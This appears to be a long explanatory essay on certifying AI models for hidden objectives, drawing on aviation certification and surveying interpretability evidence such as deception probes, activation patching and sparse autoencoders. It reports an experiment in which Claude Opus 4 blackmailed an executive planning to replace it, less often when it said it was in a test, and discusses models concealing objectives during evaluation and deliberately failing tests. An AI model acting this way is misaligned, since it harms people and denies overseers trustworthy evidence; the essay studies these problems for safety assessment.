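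The FAA's acting head defended delegation to Congress in 2019 by saying that the agency would need about 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. Congress kept delegation in its 2020 reform, but gave the FAA more control over the people who act for it and required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems. A certifier of AI models would be under similar pressure to delegate, because many of the people who can study a frontier model's activations work for its developer. If the certifier also accepted the developer's view of which threats were serious, it could check all the evidence correctly and still miss a serious threat that the developer had underestimated.

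### Where the method breaks down for a neural network

While the 737 MAX had the wrong requirements, a trained network has hardly any requirements below the level of the whole task. As Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, an engineer can require a camera system to detect other aircraft at a certain distance, but can't trace that requirement to particular weights. By the standards of DO-178C, almost the whole network is code that can't be traced to a requirement.

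Coverage is also meaningless for neural networks. A conventional program takes different branches for different inputs, but a network typically runs the same arithmetic on all of them. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for the aerospace companies Leonardo, Airbus and Collins, note that one test can therefore achieve 100% coverage. A network meant to detect aircraft could meet the criterion after being tested on a single photograph of empty sky.

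The lack of a written design that says which output is right for every input is a harder problem for certifying neural networks than randomness is. Even a perfectly repeatable network lacks such a design. A network with fixed weights can give the same output every time it receives the same input. Chatbots vary mostly because their developers add a random choice when selecting each word, and an engineer can turn that off. People still often blame the difficulty on randomness. For example, *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) describes AI as non-deterministic, in contrast to the software that existing standards assume.

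Mathematical proof can fill part of the gap. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes how researchers applied Reluplex, a program that proves statements about neural networks, to early networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. They checked ten properties, such as never reporting "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Such a proof covers every input in a defined range, which no finite set of tests can do. However, each ACAS Xu network has only a few inputs, such as distance and speed, and each input has a physical meaning. Nobody has an equally exact definition of a hidden objective to give to a program like Reluplex.

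### EASA's learning assurance

EASA's response is learning assurance, a set of planned steps for finding and correcting errors in how a system learns from data. Engineers can't trace a requirement to a line of code, so they trace it to the data, and from there through training to the finished model. They must also show that the model performs well enough on inputs it was not trained on and stays stable when the inputs change slightly.

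Aviation engineers draw ordinary development as a V, with design going down one side and the matching checks coming up the other. A joint project between EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean added a second V for machine learning, making the sequence W-shaped. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps and applies them to a camera system that spots nearby aircraft. The engineers first set requirements for the whole system and for its learned part. They collect and label images, and divide them into sets for training, validation and testing. Before training, they decide how to measure performance and how to choose between models. They then train candidates, compare them on the validation images and select one.

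Next, the engineers evaluate the selected model on the test images, which they have kept out of training. They study its failures and estimate how well it will perform on new images. They then convert it to run on the aircraft's computer and test it again, because the conversion can change its answers. A separate check confirms that they used the data correctly and that the data fits the requirements. Finally, the engineers verify the complete system. Cima and colleagues warn that trying several models on the test set can invalidate the estimate of future performance, so it needs careful control. Amodei's advice not to consult an interpretability scan too often during training follows the same reasoning.

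The procedure depends on an operational design domain, a written description of the conditions in which the learned part has to work. For the camera system, it might specify altitude, visibility, the position of the sun and the types of aircraft. EASA wants evidence that the domain has no gaps. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), EASA suggests dividing the domain into boxes and checking the data and the model's stability in each. With ten intervals per condition, three conditions give 1,000 boxes and ten conditions give ten billion, so checking every box can become impractical even for a narrow aviation task. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025) states that EASA gives developers no further guidance on how to define the domain, and the paper proposes its own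 method.

EASA does not yet accept learning assurance for functions whose failure would be most dangerous. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the agency will initially accept only models trained on labelled examples before deployment, and no models at levels A or B. That policy would rule out using a neural network to control thrust reversers.

### Explainability in the cockpit and the laboratory

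EASA also has explainability objectives, and it separates two audiences that ISO/IEC TS 6254 tends to combine. Operational explainability is for pilots and air traffic controllers, who need to know quickly whether to trust an output. Development explainability is for engineers and certifiers, who want to find out why a model behaves as it does. The second kind is much closer to interpretability.

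Neither kind requires a complete account of the model. Bezzecchi and colleagues list possible methods, such as heatmaps, which mark the parts of an image that influenced an output, and simple rules that engineers extract from a network. If engineers can't fully understand the model's logic, EASA expects extra safety measures for the remaining risk. The manufacturer of the camera system might keep the pilot responsible for looking out, or add a monitor that switches the network off when an image looks unlike the training data.

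That is sensible for a camera, because the pilot can look out of the window. It would be much less reassuring for a hidden objective, because the person or monitor providing the extra protection would need some other way to recognise the problem. EASA's approach therefore supports using interpretability as one source of evidence, but doesn't provide a pass-or-fail test of a model's internals.

EASA is turning this guidance into rules. On 10 November 2025 it published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, that would set detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the EU's AI Act. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that comments had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply these specifications to particular areas of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft of its next guidance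 paper, which adds automation that may run with no human present and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards.

### The FAA's first case and the unfinished standard

The FAA has started with individual applications. In its 2024 roadmap, it tells companies to use existing methods unless they are clearly inadequate, and to begin with functions that can do little harm. Initial approvals cover only what the roadmap calls "learned" AI, whose weights stay fixed after training, and not "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. The FAA also warns against treating AI as a person, because responsibility must stay with the people who design it.

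In an early test, Collins Aerospace built a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, replacing an algorithm that needed much more computing power. Collins and the FAA chose a level D function because the pilot can ignore the advice. Collins documented the network's design, operating conditions, training data and test results, and the FAA agreed on how this evidence could satisfy its rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, present the case as proof that existing processes can certify new kinds of algorithm. It is good evidence for small advisory networks, but the engineers could presumably compare the network with the algorithm it replaced, and the developer of a large language model has no such algorithm to compare against.

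Both agencies are also working with industry on a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE set up a committee in 2019 to write it. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, gave June 2026 as the target date, after a first ballot had drawn about 1,800 comments. The committee missed that date, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the standard as a draft, now due on 31 December 2026.

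The first edition will cover only models with fixed weights that were trained on labelled examples, up to level C. It will not cover information security or human factors. It also leaves reinforcement learning, which developers use heavily to train large language models, for later work. EUROCAE expects an analysis by June 2027 of what the standard lacks to cover reinforcement learning.

The FAA also objects that the draft concentrates on how engineers develop a model and gives too little attention to the model they deploy. One could make the same complaint about an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The FAA wants applicants to set requirements for characteristics such as the model's precision, its expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and whether the data covers all valid inputs. But an engineer could measure all of these from data, inputs and outputs, without finding out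 how the model computes its answers.

### Qualifying an interpretability tool

Suppose a developer uses an interpretability tool to look for a hidden objective, finds nothing, and drops some of its behavioural tests as a result. Aviation already has rules for this kind of reliance on a tool. DO-178C requires engineers to qualify any tool that replaces or automates a required step if nobody verifies its output. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) takes the same position on AI tools and says that the riskier it is to rely on an unchecked output, the stricter the qualification should be.

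DO-330, the companion standard for tools, has five qualification levels. The strictest, TQL-1, applies to a tool that could put an error into level A software, such as a program that writes flight code automatically. A tool that only looks for errors can miss one but can't add one. It needs TQL-5, the lowest level, if engineers use it just to automate a check, and TQL-4 if they also use its results to justify dropping other checks on level A or B software. The interpretability tool in the example would need TQL-4.

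TQL-4 might be too lenient for an interpretability tool. A review or flight test may still catch an error that an aviation tool misses. If an interpretability tool missed a hidden objective, behavioural tests might miss it too, so a certifier would have good reason to demand more. The developer would also have to state what the tool should detect, under what conditions and with what known limitations, and then test it against those statements. For hidden objectives, that largely means testing the tool on models in which researchers have planted one.

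A tool's qualification doesn't automatically carry over when the tool or its setting changes. Zietsman sets out three cases. Engineers can reuse an unchanged tool in an unchanged setting. If the setting changes, they must show that the new one is equivalent. If the tool changes, they must work out which parts of the qualification still hold and repeat the rest. Many interpretability tools would fall into the last case with every new model. A probe, for example, is a simple classifier that engineers train to read a property from one model's activations. The next model has different activations, so they have to train a new probe, and the old probe's accuracy is only indirect evidence that the new one will work.

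Zietsman would apply aviation's discipline to system prompts, the standing instructions that companies give models, instead of to the models themselves. He argues that a system prompt should define success, explain how people will check the results, and specify when the instructions expire. He is promoting his own framework, but the idea is reasonable because clearer instructions would give testers something definite to check. Clearer instructions would not, however, reveal whether a model had an objective that conflicted with them.

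### Models without a flight envelope

An aircraft has a flight envelope, the range of speeds, altitudes and loads within which its designers have shown it to be safe. EASA suggests that authorities ask similar questions about AI, including what the limits of its intended use are and what people should not use it for. The developer of a general-purpose model can't answer these very precisely, because one customer may use the model to write software, another to discuss symptoms and a third to run an agent.

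A certifier could restore some boundaries by approving a model for one job at a time. Industry would probably prefer this. The Aerospace Industries Association's *Policy Principles for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Within Aviation* asks regulators to judge AI by its role in the whole system "rather than by regulating the model itself", and to hold it to no stricter requirements than conventional technology with the same risks. The argument is sound for a system that recommends cruising altitudes, since a bad recommendation matters only if the pilot follows it. But a hidden objective in a model would be present in every product built on it. Thousands of companies could each assess their own product, most of them without access to the weights, without anyone examining the underlying model.

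Hazard assessment also depends on knowing how things fail. Engineers can list what happens if a thrust reverser jams, leaks or deploys too early, and they can usually make one part's failure independent of another's. A model with a hidden objective might fail in whatever way served that objective, including ways its assessors had not listed. A second copy of the model supervising the first would add little protection, because it would have the same weights and possibly the same objective.

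Aviation regulators can also introduce a new technology slowly, starting with level D functions and learning from service before they allow it in functions whose failure would be more dangerous. A general-purpose model can reach millions of users soon after release, in jobs of very different importance. When aviation regulators chose the target of one failure in a billion hours, they could use decades of accident records to work out what risk was tolerable and how much of it came from the aircraft's systems. Nobody has a comparable record of how often hidden objectives arise in AI models or how much harm they do, so a regulator who wanted a target for them would have to choose it largely by judgement.

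## What an interpretability certificate would claim

A regulator worried about a hidden objective could get three different statements from the same test results. An assessor could sign "Model M gave no harmful answer in 10,000 test conversations" as long as the records were accurate. To sign "M rarely gives harmful answers to customers", the assessor would also need a reason to think that customers' conversations resemble the tests. The assessor would have to refuse to sign "M has no hidden objective" on these results alone, because that statement concerns the cause of the answers and covers situations that nobody has tried.

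Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, call a safety claim fragile if an independent party can't reproduce the check, or if the evidence is of the wrong kind to support the claim. A fragile claim may still be true. The paper appeared in May and comes from Lexsi Labs, the same company as Sengupta and colleagues' paper arguing for interpretability as evidence for certifiers, so the two papers are not independent support for the idea.

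### A claim that an assessor can check

Seth and Sankarapu propose a standard form for claims. Adding the model's version gives "model version M reliably has property P in context C". Their example is a model that reliably refuses to give detailed help with making biological weapons.

M has to identify one exact set of weights. An assessor can do this with a hash, a short string that is calculated from the weights file and changes if any weight changes. Customers can't normally see which weights are answering them, so they also need a way to confirm that the developer is running the version the assessor examined. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) describes early work on zero-knowledge proofs, which could let a developer prove this without revealing the weights. The version matters even more for interpretability than for ordinary testing. Researchers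 have traced refusals to particular layers or directions in the activations of some model families, but *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, treats such findings as specific to those models and not as certification of overall safety.

The assessor must be able to decide case by case whether P holds, using test material that the developer hasn't seen. C sets out the conditions, such as the model's users, tools and instructions. A model that refuses a dangerous request in a chat window might still carry it out as an agent if someone split the request into small, innocent-looking steps.

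"Reliably" needs a number, such as a failure rate below one in a thousand. The assessor can then use the 3/n rule to work out how many test prompts the model must refuse in a row.

Suppose a developer wants a certificate that its model, M, is honest. A false answer may be a mistake, and it is a lie only if it conflicts with the model's own information. A narrow claim can avoid having to tell the two apart: "When a user asks M whether it ran the tests it was told to run, its answer matches the log in at least 99.9% of coding tasks." An assessor can check this against the logs without studying the model's activations. A broader claim, that M never states what it internally represents as false, would need a reliable way to read what M represents and an argument that the method works outside the setting where researchers developed it. *Interpretability*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security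 Institute (AISI), lists that argument as an open problem for lie detection.

A claim that a model is understandable is incomplete unless it specifies who has to understand the model and for what purpose. Barez (2026), in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, judges an explanation by whether it helps an expert notice that something is wrong. In one of his examples, a system tells a family doctor that the model linked a patient's fatigue to iron deficiency because this is common at the patient's age. The doctor knows that this patient belongs to a group in which the assumption fails, and can reject the diagnosis. An assessor could test this by giving doctors cases with planted errors and comparing how many they catch with and without the explanations. The claim might then be that family doctors using M's explanations catch at least 80% of planted errors in a stated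 type of case. Explanations that persuaded doctors to accept wrong answers would fail the test, even if the doctors found them clear.

An assessor can't decide "no hidden goals" case by case, because the claim covers every possible goal and no single answer shows that a goal is absent. Under Seth and Sankarapu's rule, the claim would be out of scope, although the absence of hidden objectives is one of the main properties they want better evidence for. As in a Common Criteria vulnerability analysis, the assessor could instead certify that a search able to find certain kinds of planted objective found none in M. The regulator would then have to decide whether that was enough.

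### Claims about behaviour and claims about absence

Seth and Sankarapu separate claims by the evidence they need.

| Claim | Behavioural evidence | Evidence from the model's internals |
|---|---|---|
| Bias or robustness stays within stated bounds | Sufficient | Not needed |
| The model has a certain capability | Sufficient | Not needed |
| The model has no hidden objective | Insufficient | Needed |
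| The model does not deceive | Insufficient | Needed |

A tester who gets a model to break into a computer once has shown that it can. A tester can measure bias in a hiring tool by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and comparing the scores. Both claims are about what the model does when given an input. An absence claim is instead a claim that the model lacks some property, regardless of what it did in the tests.

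The division is less clear than it looks in the table. A claim that a model can't break into computers is also an absence claim, and a model that fails the tests might have done so on purpose. Seth and Sankarapu nevertheless count "narrow capability bounds" among the claims that behavioural tests often support adequately. A model could in principle recognise a bias test too, and behave differently during it. It is more useful to ask whether a model with the property would be likely to conceal it, which a certifier would have to judge separately for each claim.

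### Why a clean record proves little

The argument against relying on behaviour for absence claims has a simple structure:

1. A behavioural evaluation produces a record of inputs and outputs, and nothing else.
2. A model with a hidden objective may be able to recognise an evaluation and keep the objective out of its answers.
3. If it does, it leaves the same record as a model that has no such objective.
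4. A record that both models would leave gives the assessor no reason to believe that the model in question is the harmless one.
5. A clean record therefore can't show, by itself, that the objective is absent.

The reasoning is valid, but in practice a model may conceal its objective imperfectly, in which case a clean record is some evidence that it has no hidden objective. Let p be the regulator's estimate, before testing, of the chance that the model has a hidden objective, and let q be the chance that a model with one would pass. If models without one always pass, then by Bayes' rule the chance after a pass is pq/(pq + 1 − p). Suppose p is 1%. If concealment is perfect, q is 1 and the estimate stays at 1%. If half of the models with a hidden objective would fail, the estimate falls to about 0.5%, and if 95% would fail, it falls to about 0.05%. Adding test questions helps only if it lowers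 q.

Seth and Sankarapu cite experiments in which Lynch and colleagues put models from several developers into simulated companies whose goals conflicted with the models' own. In one scenario, Claude Opus 4 had access to a company's email and learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. The model blackmailed the executive in about 55% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in about 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was in a test. The runs may have differed in other ways, so this doesn't prove that recognising the test caused the restraint, though it is what one would expect if it did. Any concealment was imperfect, since the model sometimes resorted to blackmail even after stating that it was in a test.

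Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs inside Claude Opus 4.6, a later model than 2025's Opus 4, that it recognized when it was being tested. These signs are more troubling for a certifier because testers who read only the model's text would have missed them. Recognizing a test doesn't by itself make a model deceptive, but it removes one obstacle to concealment.

Testers can respond by making evaluations look more like real use. Before OpenAI lets its staff use a new model outside a contained research environment, it replays records of past work with Codex, its coding assistant, and measures how the model tends to behave, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Such tests should lower q, but it is hard to say by how much because nobody has a collection of models with naturally occurring hidden objectives to measure this on.

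The same calculation applies to interpretability tests, with q as the chance that they miss the objective. Seth and Sankarapu admit that interpretability is "not yet mature enough to close that gap on its own". *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) lists verifying the absence of specific harmful mechanisms as an unsolved problem. The argument therefore gives a regulator a reason to look inside the model, but it doesn't guarantee that looking will settle the matter.

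### How a safety case joins claims to evidence

Few safety decisions rest on a single piece of evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives that define "safe enough", arguments for why the system meets them, evidence that the arguments' premises are true, and a scope within which all this holds. The claim about misalignment in Anthropic's Risk Report, with its four supporting claims, has roughly this structure.

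Suppose the safety objective is that deploying M should not lead to a catastrophe caused by a hidden objective. A developer could argue for this in several ways, some of which don't require M to be free of hidden objectives. The table combines arguments from Buhl and colleagues with others from *Safety Cases*, an online guide, and adds what interpretability might contribute to each.

| Argument | Main evidence | What interpretability could add |
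|---|---|---|
| M is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe | Tests of dangerous capabilities | Signs that M deliberately did badly in the tests |
| Safeguards would stop M if it tried | Trials in which a red team plays the part of a misaligned model | Monitors that read activations as well as text |
| Training gave M the intended goal | Records of the data, the rewards and how M generalises | Comparisons of M's internals before and after training |
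| M can produce only safe outputs | A very thorough analysis of the finished model | Most of the evidence |

People who imagine a brain scan for AI usually have the last argument in the table in mind, and it is the one interpretability research is furthest from supporting. In the other three, interpretability could strengthen or undermine one premise without explaining the whole model. For example, if an assessor found signs that M had deliberately failed a hacking test, the argument from lack of capability would no longer hold, even if nobody understood the rest of M's computation.

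Some people therefore think that good behavioural evaluations within a safety case are enough. They argue that the regulator needs a bound on the risk, not proof that an objective is absent, and that aviation and medical devices already manage with such bounds. Seth and Sankarapu agree when the claim can be split into separate, measurable parts. For hidden objectives, they reply that the tests bound only what a model does in the test environment. They add that frontier AI lacks the well-understood failures and physical limits that help make such bounds work for aircraft and medical devices.

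This is a good reply to a safety case that uses a clean test record to show absence. It is much weaker against the argument from safeguards, often called AI control, which assumes that the model may be misaligned. Seth and Sankarapu answer that control and interpretability address different questions, and that legal requirements often concern the model itself. But legislators can change those requirements. Seth and Sankarapu also concede that regulators elsewhere often settle for documented processes because complete verification is impossible. If a regulator only needs to know that harm is unlikely in one closely monitored deployment, it may not need a certificate about the model's objectives. If thousands of companies use a model in their own ways, it would be harder to show that the safeguards held everywhere, and the model's objectives would matter more.

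Seth and Sankarapu say they would substantially revise their position if, over two or three years, evaluators routinely caught hidden-objective failures before release without studying the models' internals, or if trials found that internal evidence was no better than well-designed behavioural tests at distinguishing aligned models from sophisticated misaligned ones.

OpenAI has recently moved towards safety cases. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star", because each new level of capability adds complexity that makes it hard to build the arguments as rigorously as in aviation or nuclear power. The company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November) describes several layers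 of safeguards and a review that a model and its safeguards must pass before the model moves from research to staff use, and again before public release.

OpenAI's argument for safety changes between those stages. 日本時事新聞 reports that during research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring to prevent harm, rather than trusting alignment alone. That argument can hold whether or not the model has a hidden objective. Once staff or customers use the model outside containment, OpenAI relies more on its alignment, which brings the argument closer to an absence claim. The reported pre-release tests examine the model's behaviour and how easy it is to monitor, for instance whether it writes out an intention to cheat in its reasoning. An internal advisory group can check the decisions and a board committee oversees them, but neither is an independent certifier.

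### Eight requirements for auditing internals

If a safety case relies on a model's internals, it needs a standard for adequate evidence. *What AI Governance Needs from Mechanistic Auditing*, a paper at the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, sets eight requirements, which its abstract summarises in four steps. First, experts in the field where the model will be used define the safety property. Second, technical auditors find and validate the relevant circuits, which are the internal components that together carry out a behaviour. Third, the auditors explain their findings in terms the experts understand and estimate how much the explanation covers. Fourth, if anyone then corrects the model, the auditors check that the correction lasts and has no harmful side effects.

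Barez proposes a similar sequence of eight research questions, and his medical example shows why the final checks matter. If the doctor has the model corrected so that it stops assuming iron deficiency, the model must still consider that diagnosis in other patients. The corrected model also has different weights, so under the claim form it is a new M.

According to the ICML paper, current methods fail two of the requirements. The first is automation, because auditors can't yet locate circuits automatically in large models. If finding one circuit takes specialists weeks, they can examine only a few behaviours before a release, and their findings may depend on which ones they choose.

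The other failure is in translating faithfully into an expert's concepts and measuring how much the translation covers. This is a serious problem for claims that something is absent from a model. Suppose an auditor explains 80% of the cases in which a model refuses a request, and every explanation is harmless. That may support a claim about why the model usually refuses, but it is little evidence against a hidden objective, which could operate in the other 20%. Without an estimate of coverage, the regulator wouldn't know how much remained unexplained. The paper also discusses two problems that high coverage would not rule out: interpretability illusions, in which a convincing explanation is wrong, and models that evade the audit.

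### A specimen certificate

*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) says that the scope of a robustness audit should define the claim, system boundary, failure modes, contexts of use, assumptions and justified exclusions. Most of this would suit an interpretability certificate. Seth and Sankarapu imagine that by 2028 a developer could give EU regulators a machine-readable certificate from a 72-hour audit. The certificate would report a probe's AUROC (the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one), the effect of disabling a component, and a hash identifying the secure environment where the audit ran. Their six-part pilot specifies how to produce such figures, but a reader would also need to know exactly what claim they supported.

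The specimen below certifies the claim that replaces "no hidden goals". The model, the assessor and all the numbers are invented. The specimen expresses "reliably" as a detection rate. The assessor found 46 of 50 planted objectives, which is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true miss rate of up to about 17%.

| Field | Certificate of assessment no. 0001 (specimen) |
|---|---|
| Claim | When Example-4 works in the context below, the search described here finds no sign of the 12 types of hidden objective listed in Annex A. |
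| Model version | Example-4, release 4.0.2. Annex B gives the hash of the weights and the full system prompt. |
| Context | Writing and testing software for business customers, in English, with access to a code repository but not to the open internet, in tasks of up to eight hours. |
| Search | Two teams spent 15 working days each with access to the weights and activations. They used probes, activation patching (replacing internal values to see what changes) and behavioural tests. |
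| Accuracy of the search | On altered copies of Example-4, the teams found 46 of 50 planted objectives and raised 2 false alarms on 50 copies without one. |
| Result | The teams found no sign of a listed objective. Their tools left about 40% of the variation in the sampled activations unexplained. |
| Exclusions | Types of objective not in Annex A; retrained or compressed versions; other tools, languages and longer tasks; deliberate misuse by customers; the overall safety of the model. |
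| Assumptions | Naturally occurring objectives are about as easy to find as planted ones. The developer did not train the model against these tests. Customers receive the weights identified in Annex B. |
| Opinion | Qualified. The evidence supports the claim, except for objectives that depend mainly on the unexplained activations. |
| Issued by | Example Assurance Ltd, 1 December 2026. The developer paid for the assessment and did not choose the planted objectives. |

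## Tests that could serve as evidence

The specimen certificate lists probes, activation patching and behavioural tests among the tools used in the search. A certifier has to know what each tool can show before accepting its results. One tool may show that a model holds some information, but not whether that information affects the answer. Another may explain one answer very well but be useless for a claim about all the model's answers.

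Most of these methods start from a language model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in a series of layers. After each layer it has several thousand activations for every token, which an assessor with white-box access can record or change.

### Linear probes

To build a probe for lying, researchers need answers that they already know to be honest or dishonest. They run these through the model, record the activations at one layer, and look for a weighted sum that separates the two groups:

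score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

Here a₁ to aₙ are the activations for one token, w₁ to wₙ are the probe's weights, and b is a constant. The usual fitting method, logistic regression, converts the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), and chooses the weights that make these probabilities best match the labels. To score a whole answer, researchers usually average over its tokens. The calculation takes so little compute that a developer could run it on every answer a model gives.

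AUROC measures how well the scores rank new answers. Suppose three lies score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two honest answers score 0.6 and 0.1. The lie scores higher in five of the six possible pairings of a lie with an honest answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A working detector also needs a threshold above which it raises an alarm. AUROC doesn't depend on that threshold, so a probe can rank answers well and still miss most lies at the threshold chosen.

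A probe could support a claim such as "probe R detects at least 90% of model M's false statements about completed tests, with false alarms on at most 1% of honest ones". But it couldn't show that M uses the information R reads, so *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) recommends following a probe with an experiment that changes M's activations.

### The deception-probe study and what came after it

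The best-known figures for a probe come from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025), which used Llama 3.3 70B, an open Meta model with 70 billion weights. To train the probe, the researchers placed simple facts after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person, and again after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. They supplied the text of the facts themselves and kept it the same in both cases, for example "The blue whale is the". *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain et al., 2026) explains that training left out the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe would learn the intention behind the statement rather than whether it was true.

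Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then tried the probe on more realistic deception, such as a model that conceals insider trading or deliberately does badly in a safety test. It reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 and caught 95 to 99% of deceptive answers at a false-positive rate of 1%. That false-positive rate was measured on answers to ordinary requests, and honest answers in a tense business scenario might be flagged more often.

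*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) describes an attempt at AISI to replicate the study. The team could reproduce the reported performance only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code, which set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens instead of whole answers. When they corrected it, detection on one set of role-playing scenarios fell from 96% to 73.2%. The correction changes the detection rates but not the AUROCs, so the finding that the probe ranks these answers well still holds.

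The recipe does much worse on other kinds of deception. Natarajan and colleagues applied it to Gemma 2 9B, a smaller model from Google, and got an average AUROC of 0.689 over ten datasets. It scored 0.984 when the model was plainly told to lie, but only 0.374, worse than guessing, on one set of lies told under pressure about facts the model knew. Probes trained and tested on the same dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The activations therefore contained the necessary information, but a probe trained on one kind of lie often failed to detect another. The wording of the honest and deceptive instructions explained about 70% of the variation in performance, far more than the choice of layer. A standard for probes would have to specify that wording, or at least require developers to report it.

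A probe can also learn to detect something that merely accompanies lying. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight earlier probes on Llama 3.3 70B while it played characters such as a flat-earther. One of Goldowsky-Dill's probes had an AUROC of 0.862 when the true answers came from the ordinary assistant and the false ones from the character. When both kinds of answer followed the instruction to play the character, its AUROC fell to 0.438. Another test asked the model to work out sums such as 7 + 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The researchers compared "(13)", which is correct but breaks the formatting rule, with "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. The probe scored 0.170 on these questions because it tended to rank the obedient wrong answer as more truthful. Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe on examples that separate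 truth from obedience, and it scored 0.976 with the characters and 1.0 on the formatting test. They expect that other misleading cues remain.

All these models lied because a prompt led them to. A hidden objective would come from training, and Cooney and colleagues tested that case by training two Qwen models to behave in secret ways and deny it. One version, for instance, assumed every user was female but said it knew nothing about the user's gender. The probe's balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on lies and on honest answers, fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52, where guessing would give 0.5. Its AUROC fell only from 0.91 to 0.75, so some signal remained but the threshold no longer worked. Cooney and colleagues concluded that lie detectors may be useful as one of several tools in an audit, but can't yet support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

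*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) tested six lie detectors on Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest answers by four open models. It set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of the honest answers in the same dataset, a stricter test than flagging 1% of answers to ordinary requests. No detector caught more than 47% of the lies on any model. In one of the datasets, models deny knowing the answers to dangerous questions that they have shown they can answer. A rule that flags every denial, without reading any activations, has an AUROC of 0.916 on Llama's answers. A certifier would therefore need to compare a probe with a simple text-based rule on the same test before concluding that the probe detects anything inside the model.

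### Activation patching

A probe may find information that the model doesn't use to produce its answer. Activation patching replaces a component's activation during a run and measures any change in the model's behaviour, which tests whether the component contributes to the answer. The component might be a whole layer or an attention head, a small unit that moves information between tokens.

Suppose an assessor wants to know which components make a model refuse to help with burglary. The assessor needs a prompt that the model refuses, such as a request for help getting into a neighbour's house, and a similar prompt that it answers, about getting into one's own. The assessor also needs a behaviour score, F, for instance how strongly the model favours starting a refusal over starting an answer. The steps are to run the first prompt and save the activation of component k, then run the second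 prompt with that saved activation in place of its own. In the notation of Lan and colleagues, slightly simplified, the effect of component k is

Δ(k) = F(second prompt, with k replaced) − F(second prompt)

If F is −4 normally and −1 after the replacement, then Δ(k) is 3, which suggests that k pushes the model towards refusing. The assessor repeats this for other components and groups those with large effects into a proposed circuit. Large effects alone don't show that every component in the circuit is needed, so Lan and colleagues add a minimality condition: removing any one component must make the circuit a worse match for the full model's behaviour.

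The result could support a claim that certain components contribute to M's refusals on a stated set of prompts. An assessor could also use patching to check a developer's explanation, for example that the model refuses because it recognises a dangerous purpose rather than a particular word. Patching is less helpful for finding a hidden objective, because the assessor has to measure a change in behaviour, and an objective that has never affected an answer in testing gives nothing to measure. The choice of prompts can also change the outcome, so Lan and colleagues recommend using several sets.

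### Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing

A researcher has to decide what to look for before training a probe or patching an activation. Sparse autoencoders make it possible to start with a list of what the activations seem to contain. As Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, explain, researchers think that models represent more concepts than they have numbers to store them in, so each number takes part in representing many concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to undo the overlap. It rewrites each activation vector a as a sum of patterns called features:

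a ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is the direction of one feature, and each f is how active that feature is. Training rewards the autoencoder for reproducing the activation a accurately and penalises it for using many features at once, so most f values are zero for any given token. From the activations for a large body of text, this produces a dictionary of perhaps millions of features and a short list of the active ones for each token.

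The features come without names, so a person or another model reads the passages in which each feature is most active and gives it a label, such as "Texas" or "deception". The training doesn't reward features that people can understand, and a label can fit the sample passages without capturing what the feature does. An assessor could claim that features labelled as deceptive were active in some of M's answers, and then read those answers closely. Finding no such feature would be weak evidence, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that these dictionaries can have unpredictable gaps.

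Circuit tracing maps which features contributed to which on a single prompt. Researchers at Anthropic trained a more readable substitute for parts of the model and used it to draw this map, called an attribution graph. The Dallas example came from such a graph. To test it, the researchers replaced the "Texas" feature in Claude Haiku 3.5 with one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". Šekrst and Geld treat this as the best standard available, because the researchers predicted a change in the original model and could have been wrong. They add that each graph took a lot of human effort.

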